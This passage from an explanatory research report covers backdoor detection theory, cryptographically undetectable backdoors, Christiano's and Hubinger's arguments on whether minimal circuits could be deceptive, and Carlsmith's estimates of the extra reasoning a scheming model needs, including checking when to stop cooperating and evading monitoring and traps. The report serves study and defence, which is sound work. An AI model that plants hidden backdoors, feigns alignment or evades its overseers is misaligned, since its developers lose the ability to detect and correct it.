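To reach the lower limit, the defender tries to predict the original function's answer on the suspect input. The defender draws a random sample of other inputs, labels them with the received function, and makes the prediction from these labeled examples alone. If the prediction differs from the received function's answer on the suspect input, this counts as a vote for rejecting the input. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth makes such predictions from m − 1 examples with an error rate of at most d/m.

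A larger sample improves the prediction, but it's also more likely to include an input that the backdoor changed. Christiano and colleagues set the sample size m just above 1/(5ε), so that at most a fifth of samples contain a changed input. The defender repeats the process with fresh samples and takes the majority answer.

In the first row of the table, each sample has 200,000 examples and each prediction has an error rate of at most 0.5%. With enough votes, the defender rejects an ordinary input at most 1% of the time and accepts the trigger at most about 2% of the time. The average of these two failure rates is at most about 1.5%, which gives the 98.5% success rate.

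The proof requires a random trigger because the 0.5% is an average over random inputs. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input on which the prediction is usually wrong.

Christiano and colleagues compare this defence to regularization, which makes a strange function more normal. They also analyse a defender who draws one random function from among those similar to the function received and checks whether the two agree on the suspect input. This works almost as well and might take less compute in practice, because the defender could start from the existing weights instead of training new networks from scratch.

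The Alignment Research Center doubts that either defence would work well against deceptive alignment. Training a new model could produce the same deception, and many forms of regularization may favour it.

### What compression does to the bound

Krishnamurthy also gives a rule that connects VC dimension to the size of a network. There are 2ᵈ ways to label d inputs, so a class needs at least 2ᵈ functions to shatter them. The VC dimension of a class is therefore at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it contains.

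A network with a fixed architecture and a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits to set, so it can compute at most 2^(16 billion) different functions. Its VC dimension is therefore at most 16 billion. The table shows the bounds this rule gives for compressed versions.

| What the attacker may choose | Limit on VC dimension | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A billion 16-bit weights | 16 billion | none |
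| A billion 4-bit weights | 4 billion | 4-fold |
| A million nonzero 16-bit weights, anywhere in the network | 27 million | nearly 600-fold |
| One rank-one adapter of 6,144 16-bit numbers, on a fixed base model | 98,304 | about 160,000-fold |

In the sparse network, the values of the nonzero weights take 16 million bits. Their positions take about 11 million more, because there are roughly 2 to the power of 11.4 million ways to choose a million places out of a billion.

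With the dense network's limit, the theorem guarantees 99% confidence only against backdoors that change at most one input in 24 trillion, but with the sparse network's limit, it covers those that change up to one in 41 billion. This is a clear but abstract form of the spare-room prediction.

The calculation is this report's own, derived from the theorem and the counting rule, and does not appear in Christiano and colleagues' paper. It gives only upper bounds. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, for example when two neurons swap places, so the real VC dimensions may be much lower and may not fall by the same factor as the bounds. The Alignment Research Center puts a neural network's VC dimension at roughly its number of weights, which would be a billion for the dense network. It adds that guarantees based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks. Learning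 often works better than these guarantees imply, which would help a defence based on learning.

#### Many answers in one weight

Rounding reduces the limit less than sparsity does in these examples, but the precision of the weights can matter a great deal. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied ReLU networks whose weights can be any real numbers. For W weights and L layers, they found that the largest possible VC dimension is typically proportional to

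W × L × log W

Ignoring constant factors, this is about 1.5 trillion for a network with a billion weights in 50 layers, or roughly a hundred times the limit for 16-bit weights.

Part of their proof uses a network that stores many answers in the digits of a single weight. The binary number 0.1011, for example, stores the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1, and later layers extract the digit for the current input. More layers can extract more digits, which is why depth raises the VC dimension. A 16-bit weight can store at most 16 answers, and a 4-bit weight at most four. Ordinary training may never produce weights like these, but a worst-case bound has to cover them.

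None of these limits depends on how readable a particular network is. The theorem gives the same guarantee for any two networks in the same class, even if one has a separate neuron for each feature and the other mixes the features together. Compression could therefore lower the VC dimension and still make the network harder for a person to understand, as the crowding prediction suggests.

### When the defender has limited time

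The theorem assumes a defender with unlimited computation, and the prediction method in its proof takes exponential time. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on an n-bit input, for example, needs about a million steps for 20 bits and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Christiano and colleagues therefore also studied defenders limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

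Such a defender can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, because the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions and then vote as before.

By contrast, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which combine bits using operations such as AND, OR and NOT. The proof depends on the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exists. Such an obfuscator is a program that rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it started from.

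In the proof, the original circuit computes answers that look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored circuit gives the same answers except on the trigger, where it gives the opposite answer. Without the key, this wrong answer looks as plausible as the correct one. The obfuscator hides that the circuit treats the trigger as a special case.

A size limit that gives an unlimited defender near certainty may therefore be useless to an efficient one. Suppose the inputs have 100 bits and any circuit in the class can be described in a million bits. The VC dimension is then at most a million, and the backdoor changes the circuit's output on one input out of 2¹⁰⁰. The main theorem implies that an unlimited defender would fail with probability at most about 1 in 10²³. An efficient defender facing the same kind of backdoor does barely better than chance once n is large enough.

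The Alignment Research Center notes that Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, but thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction. It still takes the result seriously because trained networks are already obscure in a less formal sense. It adds that a defender with the secret key could easily detect the trigger, so records of how a model was trained might make detection feasible.

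Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the same impossibility holds for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only as fast as log n. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, so a fast defence for them could not rely on learning them.

### Backdoors that weights don't reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are infeasible to find by examining a network's weights. Later work showed the same for other kinds of model. The detectors that recognised backdoored adapters from their weights don't contradict these results, because those backdoors came from ordinary poisoned data and weren't designed to resist detection.

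The 2022 result for inspectors who can see the weights covers two kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to obfuscated networks, but obfuscation this strong is still far too inefficient to use in practice.

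A user may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input before the network processes it, which can drown out the small change that activates the backdoor. The user has to know roughly how large that change is. An attacker who expects the noise can make the change larger, and the noise needed to drown out the larger change may also ruin the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

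Retraining is less dependable here than in many of the pruning experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that one of their backdoors, which uses digital signatures, survives further training by gradient descent. They leave open whether the backdoors undetectable from the weights can also survive it.

#### A narrower layer that hides more

One kind of compression makes a backdoor harder to detect. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) study deep networks whose first layer uses fixed random weights to compress n input values into a smaller number of values, m. This common way to shrink data roughly preserves the distances between inputs, and the later layers must do so too.

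The trainer builds the network so that adding a secret change to any input barely affects the output. Two clearly different pictures can then produce nearly identical outputs, which could cause a false match in a security system. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, finding any comparable pair of inputs without the secret is infeasible.

Backdoored and honestly trained networks differ by at most about √(m/n), measured by how well any test could tell them apart, where m is the layer's width and n is the input size, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This limit holds even for an inspector with unlimited computing power who can see all the weights. Narrowing the layer from 1/100 to 1/400 of the input size halves the limit from 0.1 to 0.05. It also makes the backdoor stronger, because the guaranteed gap between what the trainer and everyone else can do grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

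This doesn't contradict the theorem about VC dimension, because the inspector has a different task. A layer that compresses many inputs into a few numbers must produce almost the same output for some different inputs, so honestly trained networks contain such pairs too. The inspector can't tell whether the trainer knows such a pair. The result depends on a random first layer and doesn't cover pruning or rounding, but it shows that a smaller layer isn't always safer.

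#### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

Attackers who can only poison the training data can't hide a backdoor this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a network learns only from labelled examples. If training can teach the network which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule.

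Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the trigger rule depended on a single secret position in the text, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was a cryptographically hard problem.

The defender in this result needs examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, but an inspector who has just downloaded a model usually has none that trigger it. Reconstructing the rule is also a different task from detecting a backdoor. The result doesn't apply to the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Christiano and colleagues, because their attackers tamper with the random numbers used in training or choose the function directly, rather than relying on labels.

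### Detection by following the computation

Christiano and colleagues show that for decision trees, a simple kind of program, the defender can detect a trigger quickly by looking at how the tree reached its output. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, and each result determines the next test or leads to a leaf, which gives the output. When every input is equally likely, a leaf reached after testing k different bits receives one input in 2ᵏ.

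The defender runs the tree once on the suspect input and rejects the input if its path is too long. Suppose the trees have at most 64 leaves, the backdoor changes fewer than one input in 2²⁰ (about a million), and the defender rejects any input whose path has ten or more different questions. On the original tree, each leaf at the end of such a path receives at most one input in 1,024, so the defender rejects at most 64/1,024, or one sixteenth, of ordinary inputs.

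Now suppose the defender receives the backdoored tree and the trigger. Because the trigger is random, its path in the original tree has at most nine questions with probability at least 15/16. In that case, if its path in the backdoored tree has k questions, the two paths together test at most 9 + k bits. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits follows the same two paths, so the trees disagree on at least one input in 2⁹⁺ᵏ. The attacker may change the output on fewer than one input in 2²⁰, so k must be at least 12, and the defender rejects the trigger.

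This defence needs no sample of other inputs and takes about as long as running the tree, so it is much faster than any defence that first learns the function. The proof requires the input bits to be independent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods would work for other functions that are constant over large groups of inputs, perhaps even when the bits are not independent.

They call such a defence mechanistic because it uses the mechanism that produced the answer. The proof uses a limit on the number of leaves, but the defence must also be able to read off how specific a condition the input has met, which a limit on size alone wouldn't make possible.

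#### One function written in two ways

Thomas Read found a Boolean formula whose backdoor is obvious in one form and obscure in another. The original formula takes 20 input bits and outputs 1 when the last two are both 1. The backdoored formula outputs 1 in those cases and also when the first 19 bits are all 1. The two formulas differ on only one input, where the first 19 bits are 1 and the last is 0.

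In its plain form, the backdoored formula contains a part that checks whether the first 19 bits are all 1. Only one random input in 524,288 activates this part, so a defender who watches for rare activity would notice when the trigger activates it. But Read rewrote the formula as a long chain of nested steps that computes the same function. In this version, every combination of inputs to every step occurs at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger causes no unusual activity in any single step.

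Input bits appear 21 times in the plain version and 55 times in the nested version. Shortening the nested formula to the plain one would therefore expose the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite formulas before inspecting them, but they don't have a general method.

A model's small size helps the defender in principle because it limits how many ways the attacker can change the function. In practice, a defender with limited time also needs to see the path the model takes to an unusual answer. Decision trees make this path visible, but Christiano and colleagues offer no comparable method for neural networks.

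## Whether the smallest program for a task can harbour an unwanted goal

In the theorem on backdoors, an attacker puts the unwanted behaviour into the function. In 2018, six years before that theorem appeared, Christiano asked in an informal note, *Open question*, whether such behaviour could arise without an attacker, just because someone chose the smallest circuit that did a task well. The question is still theoretical.

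If someone searches for a circuit that has made good predictions in the past and uses it to predict the future, the circuit might contain what Christiano calls a daemon, a part that pursues a goal of its own. The daemon predicts well only because people discard circuits that predict badly. If conditions change and good predictions no longer help it, it may produce outputs that serve that goal, and tests under the original conditions would not reveal this.

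### Cutting the daemon out

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would not contain a daemon. Suppose that 900 of a circuit's 1,000 gates do the task, 60 work out whether doing it well serves the daemon's goal, and 40 work out what to do if it doesn't. On every input in the task, the 60 gates output "yes", so someone could replace them with a fixed "yes" and remove the 40 gates, which would no longer be needed. The resulting 900-gate circuit would give the same answers and never stop cooperating, so the original was not the smallest circuit for the task.

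The spare-room prediction applies most strictly here, because a minimal circuit has no spare gates. If another circuit can do the same task with even one fewer gate, the original wasn't minimal.

Christiano does not present this argument as a proof. Nobody has an exact definition of a daemon, or of the ordinary tasks the claim should cover. The claim has to exclude some tasks, because the smallest circuit that predicts a scheming opponent's moves may have to reproduce the scheming.

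The daemon's reasoning may also be tangled together with the rest of the circuit. In the example, it has its own gates, but if those gates also produced results that the task needed, nobody could simply cut them out. In the extreme case, cryptography could scramble the circuit so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could turn it into a smaller one that still did the task. A smaller circuit might still exist, so this doesn't refute Christiano's guess, but it rules out the most natural kind of proof, an efficient procedure for removing any daemon. The crowding prediction also suggests that a circuit with very few gates would be tangled in this way.

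### Description length, circuit size and running time

People call a program simple when it is short, when it needs few gates, or when it runs quickly. Selecting for one of these properties can favour a program that selecting for another would reject.

Noughts and crosses has 4,520 positions in which a player still has a move to make. A lookup table that stores the best move for each one takes about 2.3 kilobytes and gives its answer in a few steps. A search program that plays out every possible continuation might take only a few hundred bytes, but on the empty board it examines about 550,000 positions. A circuit has no loops, so it needs separate gates for every step that a program would repeat. As a circuit, the search needs millions of gates, while the table needs thousands.

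Suppose a game has a billion positions, but a search has to examine only 10,000 of them to find a good move. A program with a lookup table can find the right entry in a few dozen steps. But a circuit has to contain the whole table, so it may need many millions of gates. If the search needs 100 gates for each position it examines, its circuit needs only a million gates.

| Game | Shorter program | Faster program | Smaller circuit |
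|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Search | Table | Table |
| Larger game | Search | Table | Search |

Running time also depends on the machine. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes a task that, on inputs of length N, takes about N log N steps on a machine with one memory tape and about N steps on a machine with two. "The fastest program" is therefore meaningful only for a specified machine.

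These differences matter because a short program can run a long search. Evan Hubinger, who worked on Christiano's question under his guidance, explains the risk in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Many short programs combine a powerful search with a very simple goal. Few of those goals are what the developer wanted, but some of the programs would still do well in training because that helps them reach their goal later. Selecting only for short programs could therefore produce a deceptive one. Selecting for speed counts against a deceptive program, because it has to spend time checking whether training is over and an honest program doesn't.

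*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about length. It proposes an AI system that judges theories of the world partly by their length. Each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, so adding 10 bits of hidden instructions would make it 1,024 times less probable. This reasoning works if the hidden goal is added to a theory that already explains the data. Hubinger worries that a search with a goal could replace a longer description of how to do the task, just as the search program for noughts and crosses replaces the table.

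### A small circuit that trains another program

Christiano's question is about circuit size, and Hubinger's answer is that even the smallest circuit could be deceptive. The argument has four steps:

1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well on average works by learning. It searches for a program that suits the task it has received, then runs that program.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the program it finds is deceptive.
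3. Someone can combine all the tasks into one large task, in which each input belongs to one of the originals and the score is the average over all of them.
4. The smallest circuit that reaches a given score on the large task is the same circuit as before, because the requirement hasn't changed.

It follows that the smallest circuit for the large task runs a deceptive program on some inputs.

Hubinger supports the first premise by comparing how circuit size grows with the number of tasks. Suppose a circuit needs 1,000 gates to store the solution to each task, while a general learning procedure needs a million gates however many tasks there are. Learning then takes fewer gates than storing the solutions only when there are more than 1,000 tasks.

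The second premise relies on the fact that a fast search for programs need not favour fast programs. The circuit has to be small, but its inner search only has to find something that scores well. Hubinger expects such a search to settle on programs that are easy to find, which are likely to be short, so the risk that comes with favouring short programs returns inside the circuit. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". The inner program may still face some pressure to be fast, because the circuit needs more gates to run a slower program, but nobody has shown that this pressure would be enough.

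If Hubinger is right, the circuit constructs the deceptive program only while running, so reading the circuit would not reveal the unwanted goal. An inspector who understood every gate would find a learning procedure aimed at solving each problem as well as possible.

The argument depends mostly on its first two premises. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception or search, so it would work equally well for any other behaviour that a minimal circuit showed on one task in a set. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than the post suggested, and replied that he had discussed search to make the premises plausible. The proof therefore shows only that combining tasks doesn't remove a problem that is already there.

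### Would the smallest circuit really search?

The main objection to the first premise uses Christiano's own reasoning. If the smallest circuit leaves out every unnecessary step, it should also leave out the search and contain the search's result instead. Another commenter argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the solution down, and that this doesn't make learning the most efficient way to carry it out.

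Hubinger replied that some sets of tasks are too large for a table of stored answers, and gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. For a parabola ax² + bx + c, a circuit can calculate the answer directly as −b/(2a). No such formula covers every bowl-shaped function, so it may be hard to do better than a procedure that moves downhill step by step. The commenter accepted that a table would not work for an infinite set of tasks but still expected a collection of good shortcuts to beat a general search, and neither side has a proof.

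#### What training selects for

Even a complete answer about minimal circuits might be of little use for understanding neural networks. The developer fixes a network's size and number of layers before training adjusts its weights, so learning a program with fewer steps doesn't make the network smaller or faster. Christiano also thought the question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simple programs, for example by using the same weights in many places. It interested him because people have unusually clear intuitions about it, which might help with harder problems.

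No practical method is likely to find minimal circuits in general either. According to *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, an efficient method would make private-key cryptography impossible.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) also gives reasons to doubt that training favours search. It describes a typical network as performing at most 50 sequential steps, each with about 100 million multiplications and additions. Any step used to compare possible answers can't be used for a better direct method. Training doesn't reward short programs strongly enough to make up for this, so the post predicts that trained networks will look more like bundles of shortcuts than like search programs.

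The post uses "search" narrowly, to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that the search that matters is general problem-solving, which can rely on analogies and smaller subproblems and needn't list many candidates. The post allows that search may occur in areas with few patterns to exploit, such as random mazes, and that a network could pursue a goal without searching, much as a thermostat acts on the difference between two temperatures. Its argument therefore weakens Hubinger's first premise for ordinary networks but doesn't rule out unwanted goals.

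### The extra reasoning that scheming needs

Hubinger's argument concerns programs that a circuit finds for itself. The time a trained model spends scheming is still a disadvantage if the model schemes directly. Joe Carlsmith estimates the size of this disadvantage in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on AI systems that might perform well in training to gain power later.

Carlsmith describes three kinds of extra reasoning a schemer might do. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, which Carlsmith thinks may be fairly easy. It also has to check, often and accurately, whether the time has come to stop cooperating. This could be hard if people monitor the model closely and set traps that look like real opportunities. It may also try to undermine its developers without being discovered while they still control it. That would probably take much more reasoning, but a schemer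 could do without it.

For a rough estimate, Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform just under 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If the first kind of reasoning takes ten steps and must finish before the model can start on the task, it uses about 0.1% of the available steps.

A schemer may have an advantage because its goal can be simpler than the one the developer wanted. Carlsmith tries to put a limit on this advantage too. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million weights, or 0.0001% of the model. The real saving is probably smaller, because a schemer also needs to understand honesty in order to imitate it, so it saves only the weights needed to make honesty a goal. Even if the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, specifying one would take only 50 bits, which at one weight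 per bit is a twenty-billionth of the model.

Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". The percentages measure different things, since one is a share of running time and the other a share of size. A model might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, without taking any more time. Both effects could be too small to influence training, and choices such as when to stop training might matter more.

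#### Storing the conclusion

Carlsmith notes that the extra reasoning may need weights of its own, which would add to the model's size as well as its running time. But *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), also by Hubinger, points out that a model with memory could work out once what the training process rewards and then look it up, so the only added running time would be that of the lookup.

However, storing the conclusion is risky for the schemer. Carlsmith suggests that once "do well in training" is in the weights, further training might keep that conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. Training would then make the same removal that Christiano imagines a mathematician making. The result of the schemer's check for opportunities is harder to store because it can change.

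*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) weighs a program's length against its running time. Suppose an honest program needs 200 extra bits to store the goal that training rewards, while a deceptive one stores a simpler goal and spends 1,000 steps on each input working out what training rewards. Training favours the honest program if the penalty for each step is more than a fifth of the penalty for each bit. The post's prediction that storing a fact will usually carry a smaller penalty than working it out again is based on intuition. The post also says that the pressure against deception may disappear if a model can carry memories from one training episode to the next.

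Developers could add to the pressure by penalising computation during training, as *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) proposes. According to *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of a later argument by Hubinger, this probably wouldn't work in practice because the resulting models would perform worse than their competitors. *Musings on the Speed Prior* adds that extreme pressure on running time produces a lookup table, which can't handle inputs it hasn't stored.

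### Evidence that would bear on the question

Researchers can already bound how much a model could reason without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates upper bounds on this depth for two Google models. For Gemma 4 26B A4B, which writes one token after another, the bound is 21,235. DiffusionGemma refines a whole block of text over many passes. Its bound is 23,571 if people can read what it carries from one pass to the next, and 608,016 if they can't. Ten steps would be about 0.05% of the first figure but less than 0.002% of the last. The comparison with Carlsmith's estimate is loose, because these are upper bounds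 and a step of reasoning may take many steps of computation. Still, it suggests that the time penalty for scheming depends heavily on the model's design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) predicts that a similar measure will grow slowly as developers enlarge standard models, but says that designs that reason without words could increase it greatly.

Researchers could use models' written reasoning to estimate how long the extra steps for scheming are. *SchemeArena* (2026) uses a language model to sort such reasoning into categories, including passages where an agent recognises that its long-term goal conflicts with its assigned task. Counting the tokens in these passages would give a rough estimate of how much reasoning scheming takes when a model writes it out, but not when the model schemes internally.

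Hubinger's first premise needs a different kind of evidence, which could come from tasks small enough for a computer to find the smallest circuit by trying every possibility. Researchers could search for the smallest circuits that solve larger and larger sets of small learning problems, and check whether those circuits begin to learn or still rely on shortcuts. The circuits found in weight-sparse language models can't settle this, because they do simple things such as closing quotation marks, and nobody has shown that they are the smallest possible.

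Researchers could test the effect of pressure on running time by training networks on a task that can be solved either by pursuing the rewarded goal directly or by working out, on each input, that this goal serves another one. They could then reduce the number of layers and see which solution disappears first. If the indirect solution disappeared while performance held up, that would support Christiano's intuition for networks of that size.
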